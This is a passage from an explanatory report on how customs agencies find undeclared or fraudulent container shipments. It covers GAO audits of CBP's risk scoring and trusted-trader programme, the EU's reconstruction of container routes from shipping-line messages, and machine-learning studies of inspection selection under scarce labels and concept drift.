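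In July 2016 CBP proposed changing who must file. For cargo that stays on board, the filer could be the reseller. For goods that land in the United States and then leave again, and for goods going to a foreign trade zone, the filer could be the owner, the buyer, the consignee or an agent such as a customs broker. CBP expected to publish the final rule in December 2017.

Even a filing rate of 100 percent would not fill in missing legs, since the five items leave out the earlier route.

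### The messages CBP could not count

GAO could not calculate a filing rate for container status messages because CBP knew how many messages it received, as many as 30 million a month, but not how many it should have received. Carriers create the messages in private computer systems that CBP cannot see.

Officers sometimes notice that messages are missing. One was reviewing a container that had arrived from Guatemala in late April 2016 and saw that its latest message dated from early March. The carrier had probably failed to send the rest. Officers at four of the five units GAO visited found the messages useful for spotting odd routes and stops in high-risk places, but officials at another complained that the messages were often out of date.

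CBP had never claimed damages for a missing message. Headquarters argued that there were so many cases that units lacked the staff to pursue them all. GAO accepted that but recommended acting on the cases officers come across. CBP's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), agreed to develop a policy by February 2018.

Under this remedy, a carrier that fails to send messages for ordinary-looking cargo would rarely hear about it, because officers come across missing messages when they are already looking at a container, and they mostly look at suspicious ones. CBP could get a less biased estimate of the share of containers with missing messages by choosing containers at random and asking the carriers for their complete records. A sample of 400 would show that share to within about 5 percentage points, if the carriers cooperated and their own records were complete.

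Even if carriers complied perfectly, CBP could still receive incomplete routes. According to GAO's 2025 audit, a carrier has to send CBP a message only if it creates or collects that message in its own tracking system. If nobody logs a transfer, the carrier does not have to report it, and that leg is missing from CBP's data.

The counting problem is milder for stow plans. CBP could tell GAO which ships had arrived with a plan on file but not which had arrived without one. Officials thought compliance was close to 100 percent because port units follow up with any carrier whose plan has not come in before the ship arrives. That is plausible because there are far fewer ships than containers and each is hard to overlook.

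### Containers missing from the manifest

The stow plans have provided some of the clearest evidence of uncovered traffic. Between 22 April and 14 July 2010, CBP used them to identify 1,050 loaded containers that were bound for the United States but not on any manifest, about 12 or 13 a day. At that rate, there would have been about 4,600 in a year, or roughly one in every 3,000 containers at 2011 traffic volumes.

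CBP called the containers potentially dangerous because it had no information about their origin or contents. The risk is hard to judge, because a container can be missing from a manifest because a clerk forgot to list it or because a smuggler paid to have it left off. There is also no obvious upper limit on the number of such containers, since carriers supply both the manifest and the stow plan, and comparing the two cannot reveal a container that is missing from both.

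CBP prepared daily reports on these containers, but in 2017 GAO still had to recommend counting them to measure how well the programme worked. DHS promised to track how many there were and whether officers had dealt with the risk before arrival. It also planned to count possible terrorist matches that appeared in importers' filings but not in the manifest for the same cargo. This second count would be especially useful because it measures what the importers' filings add to the information CBP already had.

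CBP had not evaluated the programme before then because, officials said, compliance was already high. But a filing rate measures how much data arrives, not whether the data helps officers find more contraband.

### How well the risk score worked

The one-page summary of GAO's 2012 audit describes CBP's two measures of the score's accuracy as percentages of the shipments rated high risk. The body of the audit defines them differently, and the published figures only make sense on those definitions:

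- The true positive rate is the share of shipments rated high risk among those in which an examination found a threat. It was 6.3 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share rated high risk among those in which an examination found no threat. It was 3.6 percent.

So the measures do include threats in shipments with low or medium scores, if officers opened those shipments. Such threats made up 93.7 percent of all the threats officers found between summer 2011 and spring 2012.

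The first rate divided by the second is about 1.75, which is the ratio used in Bayes' rule. At the imagined port, a high score would therefore raise the probability of contraband from 0.5 percent to about 0.9 percent, a weak signal for what CBP calls the cornerstone of its targeting.

The score may be better than this, because both rates come only from shipments that CBP examined. CBP usually examines high-risk shipments automatically. It examines lower-scoring ones for other reasons, often because an officer noticed something the software missed. Good officers therefore raise the threat rate among the lower-scoring shipments examined, which makes the software look worse. Suppose that CBP examines every high-risk shipment. If officers were five times as likely to open a lower-scoring shipment when it contained a threat, the ratio for all traffic would be about 9, compared with about 1.8 if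 they did no better than chance.

The same selection makes the 6.3 percent too favourable as a measure of how many threats the score catches. The figure excludes threats in unopened containers, and most of those containers had low scores.

Random examinations would avoid the problem, and GAO had been urging CBP since 2004 to run a random sample that nobody could waive. CBP's Compliance Measurement Program does select shipments at random, and GAO judged its sampling method valid. But 3,000 random checks at the imagined port would find only about 15 violations, and perhaps one of those would have had a high score.

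CBP had never found a terrorist weapon in a container, so a consulting firm substituted shipments with materials or behaviour that it believed resembled a terrorist threat. CBP officials acknowledged that measures based on these substitutes might not reflect how well the score identifies real threats. More data on drug smuggling would not settle this if terrorists ship their goods differently.

When CBP rewrote the scoring rules to include the importers' filings, it developed five alternative versions. It estimated how many shipments each version would rate as high risk, and so how much work each would create. But it could not show that the version it chose was more accurate than the other four or the old rules. The new rules took effect in early 2011, and CBP first calculated the two rates in summer 2012.

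The true positive rate was about 20 percent under the old rules and generally below 10 percent under the new ones. GAO concluded that these figures could not be meaningfully compared because CBP had changed how it calculated them. CBP had also set no target for either rate. It did have a target for the share of containers to scan, and in fiscal 2011 it scanned 4.13 percent against a goal of 3.80 percent.

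DHS accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to compare versions before choosing one and to set targets. By its 2017 audit, GAO could report quarterly assessments for 2013 through 2015. The scoring rules identified contraband better than random inspection in 11 of the 12 quarters.

A score with no predictive value would beat random selection in 11 or more of 12 independent comparisons about 0.3 percent of the time. This result is therefore decent evidence that the rules work better than random selection, though that is a low standard. The evidence is weaker if CBP still calculated each quarter's figures from the previous year's data, because neighbouring quarters would then share most of their shipments.

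### Trusted traders

Members of CBP's trusted-trader programme, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), get lower risk scores and fewer examinations. Under the programme, which began in November 2001, members agree to standards such as proper sealing of containers. CBP is supposed to visit them within a year of certifying them and again every four years. According to GAO, the programme had more than 10,000 members in 2023, and they brought in 51 percent of imported cargo. Mistakes about whom to trust could therefore affect a large share of imports.

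GAO published an audit of the programme on 27 January 2026. Members were involved in only 1 percent of security incidents in the cargo supply chain from fiscal 2020 to 2024, according to *GAO Report on CTPAT* (2026), a summary by the consultancy CT Strategies. But the audit also found that about 4 percent of members were involved in at least one incident, which would be 400 companies if the programme had 10,000 members. Of the cases involving members, 49 percent were about drugs. Both of these figures are reported in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CTPAT Enforcement Needs Improvement, Report Finds*.

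The two percentages are compatible because one is a share of incidents and the other is a share of companies. Neither is an incident rate per shipment, which a scoring system needs.

If members bring in 51 percent of cargo and account for 1 percent of incidents, then cargo from everyone else has about a hundred times as many incidents for its volume. Some of this gap must exist because CBP examines members' cargo less often and so has fewer chances to find incidents. But examination rates alone would explain the whole gap only if CBP examined members' cargo about a hundredth as often as other cargo, which seems unlikely. Members are probably safer, but the figures may not cover the same kinds of cargo and cannot be used to estimate how much safer.

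GAO found that CBP does not collect complete data on incidents involving members, including those that members report themselves. CBP also did not consistently investigate incidents or take action against the members involved. GAO found several cases in which staff had documented a decision not to investigate.

CT Strategies argues that the 1 percent figure supports treating members as lower risk, but concedes that lower risk does not mean zero risk. That is a reasonable defence of giving members a discount on the score, but the discount depends on CBP withdrawing it when a member's security fails, and inconsistent investigation makes that less reliable. A smuggler who gets drugs into a trusted company's container benefits from the company's good record, and the declared route may be completely accurate.

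### What port coverage and seizure counts can show

Programmes that work abroad tend to have figures for how much they cover. In April 2022, ports in the Container Security Initiative accounted for 72 percent of cargo shipped to the United States by volume, according to GAO.

Seventy-two percent of cargo left from ports where CBP had arrangements to request an inspection before loading, but a much smaller share was actually inspected. CBP does not always have officers at these ports. In 2022, staff in the United States were selecting containers remotely for 11 ports in seven countries. Because the initiative relies on the same declarations as the rest of CBP's targeting, an officer in a transshipment port may know little about how a container got there.

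Seizures are a more tempting measure, particularly for a training scheme such as the Container Control Programme run by UNODC and the WCO. They are concrete, and a port unit that finds drugs in a container for the first time has shown that it can. Officers elsewhere can also learn what to look for from the details of a seizure.

The total number of seizures is much harder to interpret, because it is the detection rate multiplied by the number of violating shipments. If a port goes from 40 seizures a year to 60, its officers may have become better at finding contraband, or traffickers may have sent 50% more of it. A fall could mean that smugglers gave up or moved to another port, or that officers stopped noticing them. Seizures that follow a tip from a foreign police force are weak evidence of how well targeting works.

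An evaluator could separate some of these explanations by recording why officers opened each container, including those where they found nothing. These records would give a hit rate for containers chosen from declarations alone. Comparing ports that had joined a programme with similar ports still waiting to join would help show whether the training was responsible for the results.

### The defence that targeting is one layer of several

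DHS describes its approach as layered, with several chances for officers and software to stop a dangerous shipment at the foreign port, at sea or on arrival. It does not claim that the risk score catches every such shipment. The Coast Guard assesses security at foreign ports and visited 74 of 123 maritime trading partners in fiscal 2023 and 2024. CBP officials told GAO that their officers board every vessel arriving from a foreign port to look for stowaways and contraband. Intelligence can also lead officers to a container that the score would not have flagged.

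The argument is good if the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose three layers each catch 20 percent of violating shipments. If their failures are independent, 0.8³, or 51 percent, of those shipments escape all three layers, and the system catches 49 percent. A score that looks poor by itself could therefore be useful as part of such a system.

Suppose that all three layers use the same declarations, and that half of the violating shipments have a missing leg that hides the warning signs. Each layer catches 40 percent of the visible half and none of the hidden half, so each still catches 20 percent overall. Together they catch 39 percent. Adding more layers of the same kind cannot raise the combined share above 50 percent.

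Only some of CBP's layers depend on its automated score. The score guides the selection of containers at foreign ports, the national centre and the port of arrival, and GAO concluded in 2012 that the whole strategy depended largely on how well the scoring system worked. The trusted-trader discount feeds into the same score. Radiation scans, vessel searches and random examinations do not need a complete declaration, so these layers could catch what the score misses. Some ports also scan containers by a fixed rule, such as every seventh one off a ship.

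The agencies that run different layers of security can also fail to share information. CBP has to consider the Coast Guard's findings about foreign ports when it chooses ports for the Container Security Initiative, but the Coast Guard did not share them with CBP until June 2023, after GAO had recommended it.

Layered defence is meant to work as a combined system, but GAO reported in January 2025 that DHS had not fully assessed whether that system was effective. The relevant 2015 government plan set a broad goal of making global transport more secure and resilient, and listed five maritime activities to support it. In June 2024 the Coast Guard said it had completed three of them. However, the Coast Guard had documented no progress towards the broader goal since 2018, and neither it nor its partners had set measurable targets. DHS agreed to develop some.

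Agencies cannot count how often they stop the event they most want to prevent, because it has never happened in a container. They can still run tests with shipments whose contents they know. By May 2007, CBP had put about 26,000 mock shipments through its targeting software and adjusted the system in response. Removing one leg of the route from the mock data would show how much the risk score depends on that leg. To test the other layers, CBP would need to send real containers with harmless substitutes inside, without telling the officers responsible for finding them.

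## Recovering missing legs from shipping lines' records

CBP could not tell how many container status messages it was missing, but the messages that do arrive can reveal legs that appear in no declaration. Shipping lines create these messages to track their own containers, so an importer who declares a false origin usually plays no part in creating the record that could contradict it. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, built ConTraffic, a system that reconstructs routes from these messages.

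Besides the event, place, time and ship, each message gives the container's number, the carrier's name and whether the container was full or empty.

### From messages to a route

A container makes many journeys, and its messages run together in the data. The same box may take furniture to California, come back empty and leave again with machine parts. ConTraffic has to work out where each load's trip begins and ends, and then sort the messages into five phases:

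- someone packs the goods into the container;
- a deep-sea ship takes the container aboard;
- the container changes ships on the way, if it does so at all;
- the last deep-sea ship discharges it;
- someone unpacks the goods.

One message can fit several phases of a voyage. A message recording that a crane took a container off a ship in Busan could mark the end of the voyage or a transfer halfway, and only the messages before and after it show which.

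Chahuara, Mazzola and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring itineraries of containerized cargo through the application of Conditional Random Fields*, used a model that labels the whole sequence at once. Let x be the sequence of messages and y one possible way of labelling all of them. A conditional random field gives that labelling the probability

P(y | x) = exp(S(x, y)) ÷ Z

S is the labelling's total score, which adds points for how well each label fits its message to points for how well each label follows the one before it. The model learns the point values from sequences that people have labelled. Z is the sum of exp(S) over every possible labelling, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

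The garden furniture that went from Haiphong to Busan and on to Long Beach can serve as an example, using invented point values. Reading the discharge in Busan as final scores 1 point, and reading it as part of a transshipment scores 0.5, so "final discharge" has the higher score on that message alone. But the next message records a crane loading the same full container in Busan two days later. Reading this as the second half of a transshipment scores 2 points, and reading it as the start of a new trip scores 0.5. The totals are 2.5 for a transshipment and 1.5 for two separate trips. If these were the only two possibilities, the probability of a transshipment would be e^2.5 ÷ (e^2.5 + e^1.5), or 73 percent.

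If the model mistakenly split the trip in two, the furniture would appear to have started in Busan, and the leg from Haiphong would be missing again.

When a message is missing, the algorithm infers the most likely value from the messages it does have, according to the WCO. For example, if nobody logged the loading in Busan, the discharge in Long Beach would still show that the container had boarded an ocean-going ship somewhere, and the earlier messages would point to Busan. This is reasonable for most cargo, but the most likely route is usually an ordinary one, and customs officers are looking for unusual routes, so they need to know which parts of a route come from messages and which are estimates.

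### Reconstructing the ship's stops

A container that stays aboard during a port call generates no message, so the JRC relies on messages from other containers. Ships usually load or unload some cargo at each port, and those containers generate messages with the ship's name, the place and the time. The JRC's algorithm can pool these messages to work out where each ship stopped and for how long, then add the stops to the route of every container aboard. This is how it found the Rotterdam container's extra port calls.

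To deal with shared and changed ship names, the researchers assumed that two ships were the same ship if they had the same name and events at the same time, or if they had identical events at the same time. When two different ships share a name, the algorithm could therefore assign one ship's stops to cargo on the other. It could also miss a stop if no container in the data went on or off the ship there.

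A stop is weaker evidence than a transshipment. It shows that the container was in port, but not that anyone touched it.

Officers usually trace one container at a time. With the pooled data, they can evaluate all the containers on a Rotterdam-bound ship at once, including those that look ordinary.

### From a route to a warning sign

The most direct use of a recovered route is to check the declared origin. The EU charges extra duties on some goods from particular countries, such as anti-dumping duties on products that exporters sell in the EU at unfairly low prices. An importer can avoid these duties by falsely declaring a different country of origin.

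The JRC's *A quality assessment framework for large datasets of container-Trips information* (2016) includes a test that compares a container's declared origin with the place where it was packed. The software first finds the trip that matches the container number on the import declaration and the date customs accepted the declaration. The test then returns 1 if the two places differ and 0 if they agree, so a customs agency could add the result to a weighted risk score like any other rule.

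A mismatch does not prove fraud. A trader in Singapore can honestly pack and ship goods that a factory in Malaysia made.

The origin test needs a declaration to compare with the route. *Detecting Anomalous Maritime Container Itineraries for Anti-fraud and Supply Chain Security* (Camossi, Dimitrova and Tsois, 2012) describes a prototype that instead looks for routes that are unusual in themselves. It uses a one-class support vector machine. Most classifiers learn from examples of two groups, such as honest and violating shipments, but customs agencies have few confirmed violations. A one-class classifier needs only a large collection of mostly ordinary cases. It draws a boundary around most of them and flags whatever falls outside.

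The user decides how tight the boundary is. In the standard version, a setting called ν limits the share of training cases that can fall outside the boundary. With 300,000 itineraries and ν = 0.01, at most 3,000 would fall outside.

Camossi and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 containers and concluded that the system could be set to detect the expected number of suspicious itineraries efficiently. An agency can therefore match the number of flags to the number of officers available, but this is little evidence that the flags are right. The system could produce 3,000 flags whether 1,500 of those containers carried contraband or none did. In their abstract, the researchers report no inspections that confirmed the flags, and they leave the investigation to customs authorities.

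*Applying Knowledge Discovery and Semantics for Detecting Anomalous Container Trips* (2014) describes the JRC's risk indicators as ongoing research. Three years later, EU customs services were still using ConTraffic experimentally, according to Poulymenopoulou and Tsois (2017).

### How often the recovered routes are wrong

Chahuara and colleagues reported that conditional random fields gave "a high accuracy". In later work on data quality, JRC researchers reconstructed trips from two shipping lines' messages for 2010 to 2015, using a conditional random field and, for comparison, rules that an expert had written by hand. An expert then checked a random sample of the results.

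| Method | Shipping line | Trips reconstructed | Trips checked | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 1 | 9.8 million | 72 | 51 |
| Hand-written rules | 2 | 4.6 million | 90 | 12 |
| Conditional random field | 1 | 6.0 million | 69 | 10 |
| Conditional random field | 2 | 3.3 million | 93 | 12 |

The rules worked tolerably for one line and failed badly for the other, while the conditional random field worked reasonably well for both. By these counts, it got about one trip in seven or eight wrong. The paper reports slightly lower error rates for it, 13.2 and 11.0 percent. The samples are small, so the true rate for the first line could be from about 8 to 25 percent.

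If the samples are representative, the rules found about 4.0 million correct trips for the second line, while the conditional random field found only 2.9 million. The conditional random field must have missed about a million trips, unless it was run on fewer messages.

The researchers counted a trip as wrong if an expert reading the same messages would have filled in even one field differently, so a wrong date counted as much as a wrong country. If nobody logged a leg, both the expert and the model would leave it out, and the trip would still count as correct. The share of routes with something missing could therefore be higher than the table shows.

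To find errors without reading millions of records, the researchers ranked trips by how odd they looked. They looked for trips that lasted at least 120 days or at most five, had more than three transshipments, began and ended in the same place, or did not match their declared origin. In the three tests that reached this stage, experts examined the top-ranked trips and found about 96 or 97 percent of them wrong. In these doubtful trips, the conditional random field was particularly bad at identifying the packing phase, which the origin test depends on.

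So the features that best reveal a software error are also ones that customs officers might treat as warning signs. The Rotterdam container's four transshipments would have met one of the researchers' criteria for a doubtful record. If an agency discards every odd route, it will lose some of the cases it most wants to find, but if it inspects them all, much of its time will go to software errors.

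Suppose that 1 container in 200 has a false declared origin, and that ConTraffic gets the packing place wrong for 1 honest container in 20. Among 10,000 containers, it would flag about 50 real mismatches and 500 mistaken ones. Officers who opened all the flagged containers would find a false origin about 9 percent of the time, 18 times the rate from choosing at random. They could improve on that by reading the original messages first.

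### What EU law requires shipping lines to report

Since September 2016, Regulation (EU) 2015/1525 has required shipping lines to send status messages to a central EU directory. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Regulation (EC) No 515/97 on mutual assistance* (2023) explains that the requirement covers containers due to enter the EU by sea. Among exports, it covers only goods subject to excise duty, namely alcohol, tobacco and energy products.

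For each container that enters, the reporting period runs from when it was last empty before entry until it is next empty. If the messages were complete, they would show the whole trip from packing to unpacking, including transfers at ports far from Europe.

Shipping lines' records are weakest at the two ends of the trip. Carriers told the Commission that they do not know how their clients handle containers before loading or after discharge. A line may first see a container when a truck delivers it to the port, already packed and sealed. Member states complained that most messages stopped at unloading from the ship and that few reports showed the final destination.

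The missing destination can cost governments money. Under one EU procedure, an importer pays no VAT when goods enter through one member state, provided they go on to another. Knowing the container's final destination would help customs check whether the goods reached the second state.

The Commission expected reporting to be cheap. Before the directory existed, it estimated that the system would cost €450,000 to develop and €100,000 a year to run. It expected carriers to pay nothing if they sent all their messages, and between €3,000 and €200,000 if they selected only the required ones. Selection proved difficult for exports. One carrier had trouble identifying containers leaving the EU, so it reported all its exports.

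Enforcement depends on the member states, which must set penalties for missing, incomplete or false data. When the Commission asked, 14 had done so and 14 had not (one country sent two of the 28 replies). One mentioned fines of €125 to €1,250, which are small compared with the cost of running a container ship. Two questioned whether they could set a penalty at all, because it was unclear whether the country of declared or actual destination should impose it. Enforcement was hardly stricter in the United States, where CBP had never claimed damages for a missing message.

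### How much traffic the directory covers, and who uses it

The European Commission's evaluation, published in December 2023, covers September 2016 to September 2019 and relies largely on questionnaires that authorities answered by early 2020. Use of the records may have changed since then.

Thirteen member states said they consulted the directory at least weekly. Twenty-six used it for investigations, 23 for risk assessment and 20 for checks after goods had cleared customs. They most valued being able to trace a particular container's past movements, which suggests that officers often turned to the messages once they had a container in mind. An agency that consults the directory less than once a week is probably not using it to screen every arriving ship.

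More than 90 percent of member states were satisfied with the directory in a 2019 survey. The Commission concluded that the new data had allowed better fraud detection. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly users' opinions. To measure the effect, an agency would need to count the violations it found because of a recovered route, and compare its results with those for similar containers that officers screened without one.

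Nineteen member states also wanted details missing from the directory, such as the shipper, the consignee and a description of the goods. Without these, officers have to match a route to other records to tell who sent what. One Commission department wanted information on containers that stay aboard in EU ports while travelling between two non-EU countries. Other users noted that the directory lacked movements of empty containers, which the regulation leaves out.

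Rail is a larger omission. The Commission lists a strong increase in containers arriving in the EU by train among the new fraud risks that prompted the evaluation, but gives no figure. EU legislation has provided for a directory of goods movements since 2008. The directory is designed to include rail, road, air and post, but only the part for sea containers existed by the time of the evaluation.

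As rail traffic grows, the directory can cover all the sea traffic it was designed for and still cover a shrinking share of containers overall. This growth does not show that smugglers are switching to rail, because honest traders also like a faster journey. If smugglers do switch, the route game applies, and better detection at sea has less effect when trains offer an easy alternative.

The Commission has considered filling this gap with data from entry summary declarations, which would spare carriers from reporting twice. That would help officers find train and truck shipments in one place. However, a directory built from declarations would repeat any false entry or missing leg in them, whereas status messages are valuable because they can contradict a declaration.

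Voluntary sharing is the other option. The evaluation suggests that transport companies could give authorities access to their databases for anti-fraud work. A rail operator's movement records could serve the same purpose as a shipping line's messages, and companies might agree if they faced fewer inspection delays in return. But the companies that volunteer may be those with good records and little to hide. An agency should therefore treat traffic without shared data as unknown, and keep checking some traffic from companies that do not take part.

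### Which gaps the messages can close

The method works best for missing legs at sea. In the earlier Bayes example, learning that a container had called at a suspect port raised the chance that it held contraband from 4.8 percent to about 50 percent. Suppose the software that recovers routes misses one in eight real calls at suspect ports and reports a false call for 2 percent of the containers that made none. A recovered call then raises the chance from 4.8 percent to 33 percent. An imperfect route is therefore much more useful than no route, as long as the agency allows for the errors.

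The messages can also expose a false origin when the packing place or the first port is inconsistent with it. They are less useful when the goods travelled over land before they were packed into the container, because the recovered route starts with the packing. They can show that the description of the goods is false only if the route is implausible for such goods.

How the agency could find uncovered traffic depends largely on the means of transport. If a shipping line reports messages for a container that has no declaration, the agency could find it by matching the two sets of records, much as CBP does with stow plans. This would not work for a container that arrives by train, or for one that the line fails to report. The agency would need the railway's records for the train container, and records from someone other than the line, such as the port terminal, for the unreported one.

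## Tests of selection algorithms on customs records

An agency has to decide how much each detail should count in a shipment's score. CBP writes its own scoring rules, while other customs services have worked with researchers to learn the rules from inspection results. The researchers train a model on past declarations for which officers recorded what they found, so that it can predict which ones were fraudulent. The model then ranks later declarations that it has not seen. The researchers assume that officers inspect only the top few percent, and count how much fraud those inspections would have found.

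Most of the studies below could calculate detection rates because they used records from African countries that were inspecting nearly all their imports. The WCO supplied the records in confidence, so the studies identify the countries only by letter. These records provide much better evidence about missed violations than CBP has, though officers who have to inspect nearly everything may not look very carefully.

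Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) tested a model called DATE on five years of import data. DATE first uses decision trees to find combinations of conditions, such as a weight above 100 kg and a quantity below five. It then identifies which combinations matter for a given importer and type of goods. It predicts the probability of fraud and the extra duty that an inspection would raise.

In the test period, 2.24 percent of imports were fraudulent. Inspecting the top 1 percent of DATE's ranking gave a hit rate of 92.7 percent and recovered 49.3 percent of the revenue lost to fraud. These figures imply that DATE detected about 41 percent of fraudulent imports, compared with a maximum of 45 percent at that inspection rate.

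But this was a single test on stored records. When the team piloted DATE in a live customs service, they found that changes in trade patterns could ruin its performance. A live system also has to learn from the results of its own inspections.

### Why a route that nobody inspects looks safe

A customs agency that doesn't inspect every shipment gets results only for the ones it chooses to open. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded result of an inspection. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem at online retailers and booking sites. Card issuers may tell those firms about fraud they didn't investigate, but customs agencies rarely learn about contraband they missed.

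Suppose an agency can inspect 1,000 of the 10,000 shipments that arrive each month:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent shipments | 180 (2%) | 50 (5%) |
| Inspections | 1,000 | 0 |
| Frauds found | 60 | 0 |
| Frauds found ÷ shipments | 0.67% | 0% |

If the software counts every uninspected shipment as honest, it estimates that route B has no fraud, although fraud is two and a half times as common there. It gives route B low scores, so officers inspect only route A the next month. After a year, the records for route B show 12,000 shipments and no known fraud, but 600 fraudulent shipments have gone through. Someone who applied the rule of three to those 12,000 shipments, mistaking them for clean inspections, would conclude that the fraud rate was below 0.025 percent.

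Leaving uninspected shipments out of the calculation is better, but the rate for route B is then zero divided by zero. The software needs some other value, which is easy to choose badly. A later paper, *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020), gave a risk indicator of 1 to importers whose past fraud rates were in the top tenth and 0 to all others, and treated countries of origin similarly. An importer or country with no inspections would presumably get the same 0 as one that had passed hundreds.

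Making missed frauds count for more in training does not help either, because the records for route B contain no frauds to reweight. Zhou's *Data mining in customs risk detection with cost-sensitive classification* proposed this because accepting a false declaration can do more harm than doubting a true one. The adjustment is sensible when the records contain some frauds.

The agency has to inspect some shipments on route B. If it moves 50 of its inspections there and picks shipments at random, it has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one fraud in the first month. The agency would give up little, since the 50 lowest-ranked inspections on route A might have found one fraud in total. If the agency does not suspect route B and spreads the 50 random inspections over all traffic, only about five a month will fall on route B. The chance of finding a fraud there is then 23 percent in the first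 month and 95 percent within a year.

### Using some inspections to learn

Machine-learning researchers describe the choice of which shipments to inspect as a trade-off between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means inspecting the shipments with the highest scores, while exploration means inspecting shipments that the model has little data on, to improve later scores.

Kim and colleagues simulated several years of customs inspections in countries M, N and T to compare two ways of choosing which declarations to inspect. One always chose the declarations that the DATE model scored highest. The other did so for nine inspections in ten and chose the rest at random. The simulations began with a month of past data and lowered the inspection rate from 100 percent to 10 percent in weekly steps. Each week, DATE ranked the new declarations, simulated officers inspected the chosen ones, and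 the model trained again on the results.

In country T, where about 8 percent of imports were fraudulent, exploitation alone raised 15.6 percent of the revenue that a perfect ranking would have raised. Inspecting entirely at random would have raised about 10 percent. Choosing one in ten inspections at random and the rest by exploitation raised 56.7 percent.

The random inspections covered only 1 percent of imports, so they could have directly raised only about 1 percent of the revenue. The rest of the gain came from what the model learned. Over the whole simulation in country T, the versions with and without exploration each inspected 410,949 items. The version without exploration inspected items from 1,392 importers, while the other version's exploratory inspections alone reached 8,744. Hit rates calculated from the published counts were about 12 percent without exploration and 28 percent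 with it.

Without exploration, the model kept selecting the wrong importers. It chose 255,221 items that the version with exploration did not, and 5.9 percent of them were fraudulent. The average for all imports in country T was 8.2 percent, so selecting items at random would have found fraud more often.

One importer in the data shows how a single inspection can help a model detect later fraud. Between January 2015 and August 2017 he made 59 shipments, eight of them fraudulent, and nobody inspected any of them in the simulation. Then an exploratory inspection of a $478 shipment uncovered a fraud worth $71 in duty. The updated model began to flag his goods, which led to the detection of a fraud worth $2,387 the following April. Kim and colleagues found that the mixed version inspected 1,652 importers with a similar pattern, while the version without exploration inspected only 74 of them.

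### When exploration is worth the cost

Exploration made little difference in the other two countries. Revenue rose from 59.6 to 61.5 percent of the maximum in country M and from 83.2 to 84.0 percent in country N. It fell from 30.3 to 29.1 percent on artificial data covering a single year.

The likely reason is that trade changed more in country T. For one category of goods, two countries supplied most of the imports in 2015, but a third had become the main source by 2017. Researchers call this kind of change concept drift. A model trained on imports from the old suppliers has little data on the new ones.

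*Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) presents ADAPT, a method for setting the share of exploration automatically. ADAPT first measures how much this week's declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks. It uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one set of data into the other, scaled from 0 to 1. It then chooses an exploration share within 0.25 of that score, so a score of 0.3 allows a share between 5 and 55 percent. Within that range, it favours shares that have recently given better hit rates than usual.

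They tested it in countries M, N and T and in a fourth, C, with a different ranking model from DATE. The table shows the revenue raised in the last six months of each simulation as a percentage of what a perfect ranking would have raised. The best fixed share was chosen in hindsight.

| Country | Imports inspected | Highest scores only | ADAPT | Best fixed share of random inspections | Random only |
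|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 29% | 37% | 38% (share: 20%) | 11% |
| T | 10% | 11% | 57% | 64% (share: 10%) | 10% |
| M | 2% | 97% | 89% | 97% (share: 0%) | 2% |
| N | 10% | 78% | 75% | 78% (share: 0%) | 9% |

In country T, after five years of inspecting only the highest scores, the model was hardly better than chance. ADAPT reduced revenue by 8 points in country M and 3 in country N, where trade was stable, but raised it by 8 points in country C and 46 in country T. An agency that cannot tell which kind of country it is in should probably use ADAPT, because it risks a larger loss without it.

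The gains were clearest for importers that had not previously appeared in the model's data. In country T, ADAPT captured 13.2 percent of the possible revenue from new importers, compared with 1.1 percent for exploitation alone. In country C, the figures were 39.5 and 34.6 percent.

The agency can calculate drift scores from declarations without waiting for inspections, but the scores change only when traders' declarations change. If smugglers move to routes the data does not cover, the only sign is that some of their declared shipments disappear from it.

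### Random checks or uncertain cases

An agency can also aim its exploration at cases the model is unsure about. Kim and colleagues gave each shipment a weight that depends on its fraud score s, which runs from 0 to 1:

weight = 1 − 1.8 × |s − 0.5|

The method gives a shipment with a score of 0.5 the full weight of 1, and one with a score of 0 or 1 a weight of 0.1. It also favours shipments with high expected revenue and avoids choosing many similar ones.

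More sophisticated methods of choosing exploratory inspections did much better than random choice when the agency used all its inspections for exploration, but they made little difference when exploration made up one inspection in ten. In country T, the more sophisticated methods raised between 57.5 and 57.7 percent of the maximum revenue, compared with 56.7 percent for random checks. Kim and colleagues advise customs services to start with a simple method.

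Random checks may be the safer choice for neglected routes, because a model's confident predictions can be wrong. If a model has learned to treat route B as safe and gives a shipment there a score of 0.02, the shipment's weight is 0.14, about a seventh of the weight for a doubtful case. A random draw is as likely to pick that shipment as any other. The small random share added to the square-root rule works in much the same way. One of the methods Kim and colleagues tested switches to random checks when the model's recent results are poor, partly because importers may have worked out how it chooses.

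Exploration cannot reach shipments that have no declaration, because all the methods choose from a list of declarations. If a declaration omits a leg of the route, a random check might find the fraud, but the model will not learn to link the fraud to that leg unless officers record the real route when they open the container.

### Tests that hide labels, links and traders

Most customs services have far fewer labels than the countries in these experiments. Singh, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *GraphFC*, report that around 40 percent of 90 countries physically inspect less than 5 percent of their imports. To test how scarce labels affect a model, they hid the inspection results for 95 percent of the training data and then ranked imports from a later year. Their three countries appear to be C, N and T, judging by the numbers of importers and goods codes.

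The researchers compared DATE with their own model, GraphFC, which connects shipments that share an importer or a goods code. GraphFC can learn how an importer trades from shipments with no inspection result, and it can use evidence of fraud in one shipment to assess others connected to it. The table shows the share of fraud detected when officers inspect the 5 percent of imports ranked most suspicious. Inspecting 5 percent at random would find 5 percent of the fraud.

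| Country | DATE, all labels | DATE, 5% of labels | GraphFC, all labels | GraphFC, 5% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 21.9% | 12.9% | 22.2% | 11.8% |
| N | 82.9% | 11.5% | 80.1% | 40.5% |
| T | 28.0% | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.2% |

The loss in performance varied widely by country. In country N, DATE lost most of its usefulness, while GraphFC kept about half. In country T, both models did nearly as well as before. Singh and colleagues claim that GraphFC consistently beats the alternatives, but with few labels, its main version did slightly worse than DATE in country C.

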